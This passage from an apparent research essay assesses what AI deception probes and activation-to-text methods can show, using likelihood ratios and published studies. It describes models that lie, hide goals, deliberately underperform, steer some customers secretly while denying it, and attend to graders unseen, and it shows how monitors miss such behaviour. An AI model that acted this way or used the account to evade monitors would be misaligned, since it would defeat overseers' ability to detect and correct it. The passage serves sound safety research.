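Both ratios' differences from 1 have the same numerator, s − f, so both are zero when s equals f. The difference is divided by f for an alarm and by 1 − f for silence, so when f is 1%, the alarm's ratio is 99 times as far from 1 as the ratio for silence. But distance from 1 understates how strong the evidence from silence can be, because a ratio can't go below 0. Comparing the resulting probabilities is safer.

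The next table does this for two imaginary probes. Each scores 10,000 replies, of which 500 are deceptive, so the prior is 5%.

| | Quiet probe | Jumpy probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 99% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 40% |
| Alarms on deceptive replies | 150 | 495 |
| Alarms on honest replies | 95 | 3,800 |
| Ratio for an alarm | 30 | 2.5 |
| Probability of deception after an alarm | 61% | 11.5% |
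| Silences on deceptive replies | 350 | 5 |
| Silences on honest replies | 9,405 | 5,700 |
| Ratio for silence | 0.71 | 0.017 |
| Probability of deception after silence | 3.6% | 0.09% |

An alarm from the quiet probe raises the probability of deception from 5% to 61%, but its silence lowers that probability only to 3.6%. The jumpy probe's alarms are weak evidence of deception, but its silence cuts the probability by a factor of more than fifty. Someone could reasonably rely on the quiet probe for alarms and on the jumpy one for clearances.

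The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* resembles the quiet probe. If both published error rates are again treated as rates per reply, an alarm at the looser threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 28, and silence has one of about 0.44. At the stricter threshold the ratios are about 19 and 0.82, so tightening the threshold made both alarms and silence weaker evidence.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies likelihood ratios to tests in which evaluators send a whole model hundreds of prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. In one calculation, evaluators use 520 prompts to judge whether a model gives harmful replies to 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. A ratio above 1 favours the higher rate. A clean result has a ratio of 0.77 and a single harmful reply has a ratio of 1.54, so the harmful reply is the stronger evidence. If the two possible rates are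 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the clean result is the stronger evidence, with a ratio of about 0.07. A single harmful reply then has a ratio of about 0.15, which favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would typically give about five harmful replies in 520 prompts.

The comparison changes again if the evaluators want to know whether a model can produce a harmful output at all. Kaur finds that a clean result is then almost no evidence that it can't, however many prompts they try, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does will usually give a clean result too. A reproducible failure has a ratio of 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure would falsely report one. These results concern tests of behaviour, and Kaur leaves the same calculation for interpretability findings to later work. Still, the results count against any general rule that alarms are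 stronger evidence than clearances.

### Three ways to miss the target

A method can miss its target by being unrelated to it, by responding to a correlated proxy, or by responding to only some kinds of the thing it is named for. The premise does not distinguish between these cases.

Suppose a programming error shuffled the labels on the training examples, and the probe learned to fire on replies that mention a date. If deceptive replies mention dates exactly as often as honest ones, the probe's output is unrelated to deception, so s equals f and the premise is true.

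A probe may instead respond to a proxy for its target. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on narrow data appear to rely on stylistic features that accompany deception, such as hedging and shorter answers. Suppose a probe detects only hedging, and detects it perfectly. Suppose also that hostile questions make the model more likely to hedge and to deceive, but that deceiving doesn't itself make it hedge. On Borsboom's causal definition, this probe doesn't measure deception.

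Now suppose that 60% of deceptive replies contain hedging and 20% of honest ones do. The probe's sensitivity for deception is 60% and its false-positive rate is 20%, so the ratios are:

alarm: 0.60 / 0.20 = 3

silence: 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5

With a prior of 5%, an alarm raises the probability of deception to 13.6% and silence lowers it to 2.6%. This is weak evidence by the medical rule of thumb, and whether 13.6% justifies an investigation depends on what the investigation costs. But a probe that doesn't measure its target has still provided evidence, so the premise is false as stated.

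A little algebra shows when it would be true. Let the probe fire with probability a when the proxy is present and b when it is absent. Let the proxy be present in a share p of deceptive replies and a share q of honest ones. If the probe responds to deception only through the proxy, then:

s − f = (a − b)(p − q)

The probe is worthless if a = b, meaning it doesn't track the proxy, or if p = q, meaning the proxy doesn't track deception. Otherwise, both outputs carry some information. The objection holds only if one of these equalities does, and a probe can "respond to the wrong thing" without either being true.

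The proxy limits how good the probe can get. If the hedging probe made mistakes, firing on 90% of hedged replies and 10% of the rest, its ratios for an alarm and a clearance would be about 2.2 and 0.57. Improving the probe could bring them back to 3 and 0.5, but no further. Kaur makes a similar point about tests of behaviour, that rescoring the raw results cannot raise the limit on how much we can learn from them.

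A method can also miss its target by covering only part of it. *Telling FIBS* (2026) notes that earlier probes mostly targeted a narrow class of deception and that models may represent different forms of deception differently. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), probes detected one misaligned model 96–100% of the time but missed another kind.

This example again uses 10,000 replies, of which 350 are lies, 150 mislead the user with true statements, and 9,500 are honest. A lie detector flags 90% of the lies and 2% of the other replies. It raises 508 alarms, 318 of them on deceptive replies, so the probability of deception after an alarm is about 63%. It raises no alarm on the other 9,492 replies, of which 35 are lies and 147 are misleading truths. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the probability of deception from 5% to about 1.9%.

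All of that improvement comes from a lower probability of lies. The probability that a reply is a misleading truth rises slightly, from 1.5% before the test to 1.55% after silence, because silence mostly rules out lies and makes everything left a little more likely. A developer who worries mainly about misleading truths therefore learns nothing useful from silence.

The developer might hope that weak evidence from silence would add up over many conversations. Kaur gives the formula for a run of n independent trials in which nothing happens:

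[(1 − s) / (1 − f)]ⁿ

If a deceptive model had an independent 30% chance of setting off the quiet probe from the earlier table in each conversation, ten conversations without an alarm would have a combined ratio of about 0.03. That would lower a 5% probability of deception to 0.16%.

But the chances aren't independent if the misses have a common cause. A model that misleads people only with true statements could get through ten thousand conversations monitored by the lie detector as easily as ten, apart from false alarms. Kaur warns about a milder version of this problem in existing tests, which often use many prompts written from one template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, the effective sample size is less than a third of the number of prompts. A hundred prompts count as one trial if the evaluator chooses each one based on the last reply.

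### Messick's two threats

Educational testing has names for two of these faults, which Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes as major threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when scores also reflect other things, as when a history exam is so hard to read that it partly tests reading. Partial coverage is construct underrepresentation. Responding to a proxy is usually a case of construct-irrelevant variance, though a method that responds only to a proxy leaves out the construct entirely.

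Messick was writing about assessment in general and didn't connect these threats with alarms and clearances. The connection is an inference from the two likelihood ratios. Leaving out part of the construct lowers sensitivity, because the method doesn't fire on the cases it leaves out. Responding to irrelevant features tends to raise the false-positive rate, because some honest replies have those features. The two threats affect the outputs quite differently, as the next table shows for a very good probe and two damaged versions, all with a prior of 5%.

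| Probe | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Deception after an alarm | Deception after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 98% | 1% | 84% | 0.11% |
| Never fires on half of all deceptive replies | 49% | 1% | 72% | 2.6% |
| Also fires on many honest replies | 98% | 20% | 20.5% | 0.13% |

When the probe covers only half the construct, an alarm is still strong evidence of deception, but the probability of deception when the probe doesn't fire is about 25 times as high as before. If the probe instead reacts to irrelevant features as well as deception, most of its alarms are false, though its not firing is still nearly as good evidence that there is no deception. The probes in *Position* that fired on harmless sarcasm and recited lines have this second problem.

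So underrepresentation mainly weakens clearances, and irrelevant variance mainly weakens alarms. There are exceptions because, as Messick points out, irrelevant features can lower scores as well as raise them. Poor readers score lower on the hard-to-read history exam than their knowledge of history warrants. A harmless feature of a reply, such as its length or language, might likewise lower a probe's score. If such a feature silenced the undamaged probe on a random half of all replies, its sensitivity would fall to 49% and its false-positive rate to 0.5%. The alarm's ratio would still be 98, but the ratio for silence would rise from 0.02 to 0.51, so the irrelevant feature would weaken only the clearances.

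Messick also says that both threats operate in every assessment. A probe will miss some deception and react to some things that aren't deception, so its developer can't assume that only its alarms or only its clearances are affected. A developer who finds that a probe fires on sarcasm has learned nothing about how many kinds of deception it misses.

### When the correlation shifts

The colleague can reasonably reply that these calculations use values of s and f that the staff don't know for the model they are about to release. The staff measured them on earlier models or on examples invented for the purpose. If they don't know why a proxy correlates with deception, they don't know when it will stop doing so. The correlation might fail because the new model has a different style, or because its training rewarded it for hiding the feature that the probe detects.

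Medicine has a version of this problem. Baeyens and colleagues recommend likelihood ratios partly because the ratios don't depend on how common a condition is, so a doctor can still use them in a clinic where the condition is rarer. But they also note that tests look more accurate when studies leave out patients with mild or borderline forms of the condition. The ratios can therefore change when a clinic sees different kinds of case.

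The polygraph is an even closer parallel, because it too is supposed to detect deception through a proxy. According to one theory of how it works, lying causes psychological arousal, which changes sweating, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. Arousal also accompanies other states, such as an innocent person's fear of an unjust accusation.

The National Research Council argues that good accuracy figures are necessary but not sufficient for trusting a polygraph test. In a typical experiment, some volunteers commit a mock crime and lie about it. If the polygraph identifies them, researchers can conclude only that it works on similar people in similar situations. Trained spies have strong reasons to learn how to beat the test and are hard to recruit for a study, so the result doesn't show that it will work on them. Accuracy can look high because no one in the study used a good countermeasure.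 To trust the test in new cases, the Council wants evidence of construct validity, including a tested theory of how deception produces the readings.

Its comparison with airport X-ray machines shows what such a theory adds. Engineers know how different materials appear in an X-ray image, so they have some basis for predicting whether a machine would reveal a weapon hidden in a new way. With only a record of past successes, they would have to wait until someone tried it to find out.

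*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can fail after passing its tests. In the experiment, a language model plays a game in which its instructions contain a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained probes to read the true bit from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit always matches the answer the game calls for, so the training data can't determine which of the two a probe learns to read. In conversations with rivals, the two are always opposites.

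Two of these probes, both reading Llama-3.1-8B, had perfect accuracy on fresh conversations with allies. On the same set of conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other had 0.080, where 0.5 is chance. The second probe ranked most of the cases backwards. If a developer tried to catch lies by checking whether the model's answer matched the bit that this probe had read, the two would tend to match when the model lied. The check would therefore tend to miss lies and do worse than guessing, and no test on allies would have revealed the problem.

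The game is very different from real use. The model answers with a single character, and because the prompt states the bit, the probes may only be detecting a stored copy of the prompt. Still, the game proves the colleague's point that two probes can give identical results on every available test and opposite results on the cases that matter.

A shift's effect on alarms and clearances depends on the probe. The hedging probe had a ratio of 3 for an alarm and 0.5 for silence. Suppose the new model's training penalised hedging whenever the model was deceiving someone, so that hedging now appears in 20% of deceptive replies, the same as in honest ones. Both ratios are now 1. The staff still believe that an alarm means a 13.6% chance of deception and silence a 2.6% chance, but the true figure is 5% in both cases. They would have trouble noticing, because the share of replies that set off the probe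 would fall only from 22% to 20%. If the training cut hedging in deceptive replies to 10%, the alarm's ratio would be 0.5, and an alarm would be evidence of honesty.

Now suppose a lie detector fires on 90% of deceptive replies and 0.2% of honest ones. If 5% of replies are deceptive, an alarm raises the probability that a reply is deceptive from 5% to 96%, and silence lowers it to 0.5%. Suppose training has taught the new model to mislead people mostly with true statements, so the detector fires on only 9% of its deceptive replies and still on 0.2% of its honest ones. Silence now lowers the probability only from 5% to 4.6%, so clearances are almost worthless. An alarm still raises it to 70%, even though the ratio of the detection rate to the false-positive rate has fallen from 450 to 45.

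Only the clearances fail here, because the lie detector had a very low false-positive rate. At 0.2%, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of at least 10 as long as the detector fires on 2% or more of deceptive replies. A clearance has a ratio of 0.1 or less only if the detector fires on at least about 90% of them. A large error in the staff's estimate of sensitivity can therefore make a clearance unreliable while leaving an alarm useful.

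They can also check the false-positive rate on the new model more easily than its sensitivity. If the probe fires on 20 out of 10,000 ordinary replies, and no more than 5% of the 10,000 are deceptive, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.21%. The staff don't need any confirmed examples of deception for this calculation, though the replies should resemble the ones on which they plan to use the probe. To measure sensitivity, they would need replies from the new model that they already knew were deceptive. They can't infer sensitivity from a fall in the number of alarms, because it could mean either that the model has become more honest or that the probe has stopped working.

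Even serious doubt about the probe weakens clearances more than alarms. Suppose the staff think there is a 50% chance that the lie detector has lost all connection with deception in the new model and now fires on 0.2% of replies, deceptive or honest. Suppose also that this chance is the same whether or not a given reply is deceptive. Averaging over the two possibilities gives a sensitivity of about 45%. An alarm on a single reply would still raise the probability of deception from 5% to 92%, while silence would lower it only to 2.8%. More silences wouldn't resolve the doubt, since a probe with no connection to deception would stay silent on nearly everything.

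This answer to the colleague works only for a probe that seldom fires on honest replies. It doesn't work for the hedging probe, whose alarms were never worth much and which can lose its value without any visible change. It also assumes that the staff have some reason to think the probe fires more often on deceptive replies than on honest ones, which a low false-positive rate alone can't show. The National Research Council accepts that a test may be accurate enough to be useful in certain settings even if the theory behind it is weak, but someone has to test it in those settings first.

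Jayabahu recommends testing probes on cases where the possible targets differ, such as conversations with rivals in the game. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation ranked the rival cases perfectly in the main experiments, although they also had about twice as many training examples. The method requires reliably labelled deceptive examples, and a developer may have none from a model that nobody has caught deceiving anyone.

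## What tests of current methods show about what they measure

The developer in the running case isn't alone in lacking labelled examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that nobody can yet test a deception detector properly, because the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

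### Why known cases of deception are scarce

Smith and colleagues study strategic deception, so anyone who labels a reply as deceptive makes a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. They take a practical view of such claims, in which a model has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it does. Even so, they find the labels in existing tests hard to defend.

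Some misleading behaviour is only a reflex, as when a stick insect fools predators without trying to. Researchers can train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but such a model has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

Other examples may be fiction. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility under the White House. After a security incident, the President asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described the agent snapping to attention and locking eyes with him. MASK would count this response as dishonest, though it reads more like fiction. When the researchers asked Gemini who was most likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

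A prompt can also change what a model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. If Gemini accepted the instruction as true, it wasn't lying when it called itself Qwen. In another test, a user asks a multiple-choice question and says that the right answer will help him build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan, which a model trying to deceive him would be unlikely to reveal.

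If a probe's "deceptive" examples are really role-play, its published sensitivity measures how well it detects role-play. That figure may overstate or understate how well the probe detects deception, so bad labels undermine both its alarms and its clearances. Smith and colleagues also say that there must be evidence that a detector gives a useful signal before anyone responds to it in a way that takes substantial resources, and they include deeper investigation among such responses. This rules out acting on an untested probe, but it doesn't imply that an investigation and a public assurance need the same amount of evidence.

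Showing that a model doesn't deceive raises a further difficulty, because a detector trained on some kinds of deception will catch others only if the model does something similar internally each time. Whether models do is an open question. Smith and colleagues compare deception to discovered attacks in chess, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. A chess program can play these often without representing the idea, because each one can emerge separately from a search through the possible moves. If deception works like this, no search for a common internal sign could show that a model doesn't deceive, though a single clear case would still show that it does.

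### Why one error rate is easier to estimate

If the model is mostly honest, ordinary use produces many honest replies and few deceptive ones, so there is much more evidence about the probe's false-positive rate than about its sensitivity. If the probe flags none of 3,000 honest replies, the staff can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate on similar replies is below 0.1%. If it flags all ten known deceptive replies, they can be 95% confident only that its sensitivity is above 74%. To raise that figure to 99%, they would need about 300 known deceptive replies, all flagged.

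Both calculations treat the replies as independent random samples. The staff can draw a nearly random sample of ordinary traffic, but not of deception, because they know only about the cases someone caught.

A few undetected lies in ordinary traffic have little effect on the estimate of the probe's false-positive rate. Raising the threshold until the probe flags almost no ordinary traffic would be worse, because if the model often deceives its users, this would tune the probe to miss that deception.

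A correction to the Apollo probe's reported sensitivity weakens the case for using it to clear replies of deception much more than the case for using it to flag them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work, found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold, and got 73.2% after correcting it. The likelihood ratio for an alarm falls from 96 to 73, and both are very strong evidence of deception. The ratio for no alarm rises from 0.04 to 0.27, which by the medical rule of thumb changes it from strong evidence against deception to weak evidence.

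### Different kinds of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied how well probes based on Apollo's method detect different kinds of deception. The method uses pairs of instructions, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other telling it to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers then present the same factual sentence as the model's reply to both. They leave out the last few tokens so that the probe has to learn from the instruction rather than from whether the sentence turns out to be true.

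The team tested the standard probe on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies, all from the model Gemma 2 9B. The probe's AUROC was 0.984 on a collection in which the instructions simply tell the model to lie. On a MASK collection about well-known facts it was 0.374, which means the probe tended to give honest replies higher scores than deceptive ones. The team also wrote new pairs of instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The probe for lying under pressure had an AUROC of 0.697 on the same MASK collection.

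On each of the ten collections, at least one of these specialised probes beat the standard one. The average AUROC was 0.689 for the standard probe, 0.721 for the best single replacement, and 0.797 when the team picked the best specialised probe for each collection. The last figure is an upper bound, because the team chose each probe after seeing its results.

Smith and colleagues' doubts apply here too. A low score on MASK could mean that the probe missed deception, or that Gemma was playing a part rather than deceiving. When the team trained and tested probes on the same collection, they scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. The activations clearly differ between replies with the two labels, but a probe can score that well by detecting any difference between them, whether or not that difference is deception.

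A flag from a specialised probe is still good evidence of deception if the probe rarely flags honest replies, although Natarajan and colleagues note that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play. If the probe doesn't flag a reply, that is evidence only against the kind of deception it detects. The developer could cover more kinds by running many probes at once. The absence of any flag would then be more informative, but a flag would be weaker evidence because false alarms add up. Sixteen probes that each independently flag 1% of honest replies would together flag about 15% of them.

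Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which types of deception concern them and choose a probe that detects those types. This works when the probe is used as an alarm, because staff can decide what to monitor for. But a public statement that a model is honest also covers types of deception that nobody chose to look for, so such a probe is not enough to support it.

Some evidence suggests that different kinds of lies share a pattern. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies from one model family also detected lies from another family, elicited with a different prompt template, and that the pattern carried over between languages. If this result holds up, a good probe that detects no lies would be evidence against more kinds of lying than Natarajan's results suggest. But the lies came from prompt templates, one of them a role-play, so the shared pattern could be specific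 to lying on request.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares lies that models tell on instruction with lies they tell unprompted, and fabrications with omissions. It finds that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not reliably go together. This is further reason not to judge what a probe measures by altering activations along its direction.

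### Models trained to lie

The developer is mainly worried about a model that acquired a secret during training and hides it without being prompted to lie. Cooney and co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute describe two hopes for detecting such lies, which require different standards of evidence. The weak hope is that a detector will be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it responds to something correlated with lying, such as general misbehaviour. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is at least a 95% chance that the model does not believe it has a certain goal.

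This is close to the view of the staff member who wants two bars, but not identical, because an auditor could also use the strong hope to accuse a model by claiming that it knows it has a harmful goal.

Researchers test lie detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky isn't green. The researchers therefore trained 13 new model organisms whose written reasoning reveals that they are lying. One acts on a belief that its user is a woman, choosing feminine word forms when the user asks it to translate a sentence into French. When asked directly, it denies knowing the user's gender, but its reasoning states both the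 belief and the plan to deny it.

The team measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = [s + (1 − f)] / 2

When the team prompted models to lie, the methods that read activations or answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85. On models trained to lie, the medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Scores fell to about 0.5 for both the Apollo probe and an older method that uses the probabilities a model gives to its answers to unrelated questions.

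At exactly 0.5, s equals f, so alarms and clearances are equally worthless. If the new model lies the way these organisms do, and the staff have only those two detectors, the colleague is right and a lower bar has no benefit.

The best probe, a new one, scored 0.65. That means the share of lies it catches (s) exceeds the share of honest replies it flags (f) by 30 percentage points, but the score doesn't show whether its flags or its passes are more informative. A detector that catches 31% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies would score 0.65, and so would one that catches 99% and flags 69%. The first would be good for raising alarms and the second for clearing replies, so anyone deciding how to use a detector needs to know both rates.

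A language model that read the organisms' reasoning did best, at 0.82, partly because the team had picked beliefs that show up there. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this. Researchers need some way to detect a lie to prove that a model is lying, so they can test detectors only on lies that are already detectable. Every estimate of sensitivity therefore omits lies that leave no trace, but clearing a model requires ruling those out too.

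### One denial, two models

In October 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported much better results on some of the same organisms in *Telling FIBS*. They had read Smith and colleagues and chose an easier target. Their probes are meant to detect knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes are false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. A true statement counts if the model believes it is false. Keeping quiet, as the estate agent does about the flooding, does not count. The researchers claim less than they would by calling these "deception probes", so they have less to prove.

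The researchers put together 163,016 transcripts, half with a knowing falsehood and half without, and trained the probes on up to 152,980 of them. The conversation or common knowledge establishes what is true, so the researchers can label a falsehood without investigating the model. They made about three-quarters of the transcripts by taking an existing honest or dishonest answer and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by a yes or a no. A yes is honest after an honest answer and false after a dishonest one, and a no is the reverse. If these combinations are equally common, a probe that reacted only to the word, or only to an earlier lie, would be right about half the time. The makers of earlier probes often didn't rule out these two shortcuts.

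A probe might still learn to detect contradictions rather than beliefs, because a false statement in the training transcripts usually contradicts something earlier in the conversation. To check, the researchers used two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, though only one has it. After the researchers removed the written reasoning, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, and nobody could tell from the text which denials were lies. The probe caught 94% of the false denials and flagged 3% of the true ones.

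These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 31 for an alarm and 0.06 for silence. Both outputs are strong evidence, so the staff could rely on either for this one kind of lie. The result is also hard to explain by style, which could plausibly explain the results of earlier probes.

A second test compares replies from a single model, some denying the goal it has and others denying goals it doesn't have, which makes it less likely that the probe merely told two different models apart. The researchers ran this test on eight organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, and the AUROC was above 0.90 on five. The activations therefore did contain the information, and the earlier failure was at least partly due to the detectors. The two studies' main scores aren't directly comparable, because AUROC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while balanced accuracy depends on a fixed threshold.

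In this test, the researchers included only lies that a separate monitor had flagged by reading the model's written reasoning. The probe didn't see that reasoning, but the test excluded any lie that the reasoning showed no sign of. The sensitivity figure therefore applies to models that reason openly about their secrets.

A much simpler method also did about as well. The researchers asked each organism whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying. The median AUROC was 0.913 for this comparison and 0.908 for the probe. The probe may be detecting the same partly suppressed admission. If so, a model better trained to deny being untruthful might evade both methods.

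The study also included lies from models that had not been trained to lie for research. Models from Chinese developers often repeat the official line on politically sensitive questions, and on all but the smallest of these models, the probes separated false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. The researchers used another language model to label the answers and dropped answers whose labels were uncertain, so the test contained only the clearer cases.

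On the eighth organism, which the FAR.AI team built, a flag from the probe was useful evidence that the model was hiding a goal, but the absence of a flag did not show that the model had no such goal. When its instructions identify the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards renting from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. It behaves normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers, at a false-positive rate of 2%. When free users asked about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials, no higher than its rate for honest answers.

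The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If they are right, the probe measured what it should in both conditions. But even if the probe were right about every reply, an auditor who asked questions only as a free user would wrongly clear a model that misleads its business customers.

The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. The researchers again argue that the model may not believe it has the goal, and they have some evidence for this, because the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But a developer who explains every apparent miss by saying that the model didn't believe it was lying will never discover the probe's real failures.

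### Turning activations into text

Anthropic has used a different kind of method in checking its own models before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a pair of language models that work together. The first takes the activations at one token and writes a few short passages about them. The second reads only those passages and tries to recreate the activations. Training rewards the pair for making this error small:

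‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the recreated one. The finished pairs recover about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

That goal doesn't require the text to be true. The text stays readable because the researchers first trained the pair on summaries by another model, which was told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about". Some passages make false claims, such as that a prompt included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". After checking many such claims, the researchers found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims which recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. But they could check only claims about the prompt, while an alarm would rest on claims about the model's reasoning, which nobody can look up.

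The researchers therefore looked for other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The passages mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that its training data included translated questions with untranslated answers. The researchers later found such data.

In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The passages indicated that the model had already worked out the answer, and a second interpretability method supported this. The passages also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch and hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A team that treated the word "deception" as proof of a plan to deceive would have been wrong.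 In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, Anthropic says it tries to confirm findings independently before fully trusting them.

Researchers have mainly used the method to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. Because no one can observe this suspicion directly, they changed things that ought to affect it, for example by rewriting test prompts to look more realistic. The method's readings generally moved in the expected direction. This is close to the causal test that Borsboom's definition calls for.

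The team also ran the method on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work. It flagged two, both of which were conversations about designing tests. So the false-positive rate seems low, though the method may respond to the topic of testing as well as to the suspicion.

Some transcripts offer a check on the method's sensitivity because the model stated its suspicion in them. In a test that gave it the chance to blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The method flagged fewer of these transcripts than simply reading the text did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even right beside the words stating the model's suspicion, the method's passages often didn't mention it. If the method can miss a suspicion the model has just written down, its failure to report one is poor evidence that the model has none.

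Anthropic also reports an exercise in which an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a model organism. Without access to the organism's training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% without it. The method therefore makes the auditor better at raising alarms. But even if the auditor never flagged a model that had no hidden motive, an audit that found nothing would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.85 to 0.88, which would hardly change the odds that the model has one.

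### Two results from Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal directions they associate with the model suspecting a test. They wanted to see how the model behaves without that suspicion. It became moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse, deceive people unprompted and leave out important information.

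As a control, the researchers suppressed directions that should have meant nothing. Suppressing one of these reduced how often the model mentioned being tested about as much as suppressing the real directions did. A drop in such mentions therefore doesn't show that the researchers removed the model's suspicion that it was being tested, because any interference with the activations might have the same effect.

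The control weakens two conclusions, but not equally. The increase in deception might come from the disturbance rather than the loss of suspicion, but it is still a reason to look further. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the model's outward behaviour didn't become more misaligned. To infer from this that the model will behave well when it really doesn't suspect a test, Anthropic has to assume that the suppression worked, which the control casts doubt on.

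In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying the grader, the program that scores its answers, in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Anthropic also used a model to translate samples of Opus 4.8's activations into text. In about 5% of episodes, the translations showed signs that Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, including some episodes where neither the prompt nor Opus 4.8 had mentioned grading.

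Most of the 5% is simple awareness, so comparing it with the 0.1% does not show that the model hides 98% of its scheming. The closer match to the 0.1% is awareness that the model seemed to exploit, at about 0.5%. Anthropic notes that this figure depends on how it words the prompt and includes cases it considers harmless. Some of the 5% may also be error. In the coding transcripts from Opus 4.6, the similar method had a noise level of about 4%, though for a different kind of awareness.

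The figures are strong enough to justify reading those episodes more closely. They also suggest that the model can be aware of its grader without mentioning it, so the decline in such remarks during training doesn't establish that the model stopped thinking about its grader. Anthropic says that reading the written reasoning may not be enough to monitor for this awareness. The internal method can't rule it out either, because nobody knows how much awareness the method misses.

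### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

The control on Opus 4.8 was useful because it tested the assumption that suppressing a direction removes what its label refers to. Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu's *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), which is unrelated to the earlier *Position* paper, examines how often researchers state such assumptions. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by finding the internal parts that cause it.

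Lin and Liu describe a common mistake they call "validation metric substitution", in which a team intervenes on part of a model, sees the expected change in behaviour, and reports a high score as proof that this part is the cause. They describe an earlier study in which researchers altered the direction that supposedly carried a certain feature and got the expected change. That result alone would have looked like confirmation, but the researchers got the same change when they altered a direction at right angles to the first.

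An audit of ten papers found that none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, and none included a test that could have shown those claims to be false. Five papers treated a good score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and three partly did so. The other two, both about how interpretability methods fail, clearly distinguished the score from the claim.

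Those numbers make the audit look stronger than it is. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person coded them. Six of the papers discussed some of their assumptions, but not in a dedicated section. In a follow-up, two coders found no dedicated section in any of 30 papers, but they worked from titles and abstracts, where such a section would be hard to spot. They agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper had disclosed its assumptions.

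Lin and Liu want authors to say how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed. For a deception probe, the answer would often differ between a flag and a clearance. If the Apollo team had stated its assumption that prompted lies resemble trained ones, a developer could have seen that a low false-positive rate on ordinary replies doesn't depend on that assumption, but every clearance of a newly trained model does.

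## How the cost of error changes the evidence needed to act

The developer's staff know from tests of current methods roughly how often their probe flags honest replies, but they have a poor idea of how much deception it misses. They still have to decide whether to investigate the model and whether to release it. The staff member who wants two bars argued that a false alarm wastes some time, while a false clearance may put a deceptive model into public use. This answers the objection's fourth premise, that a validation bar is a demand for evidence of validity. She thinks the bar determines when the staff may act on an output, and that this depends on how bad each mistake would be.

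### The action threshold

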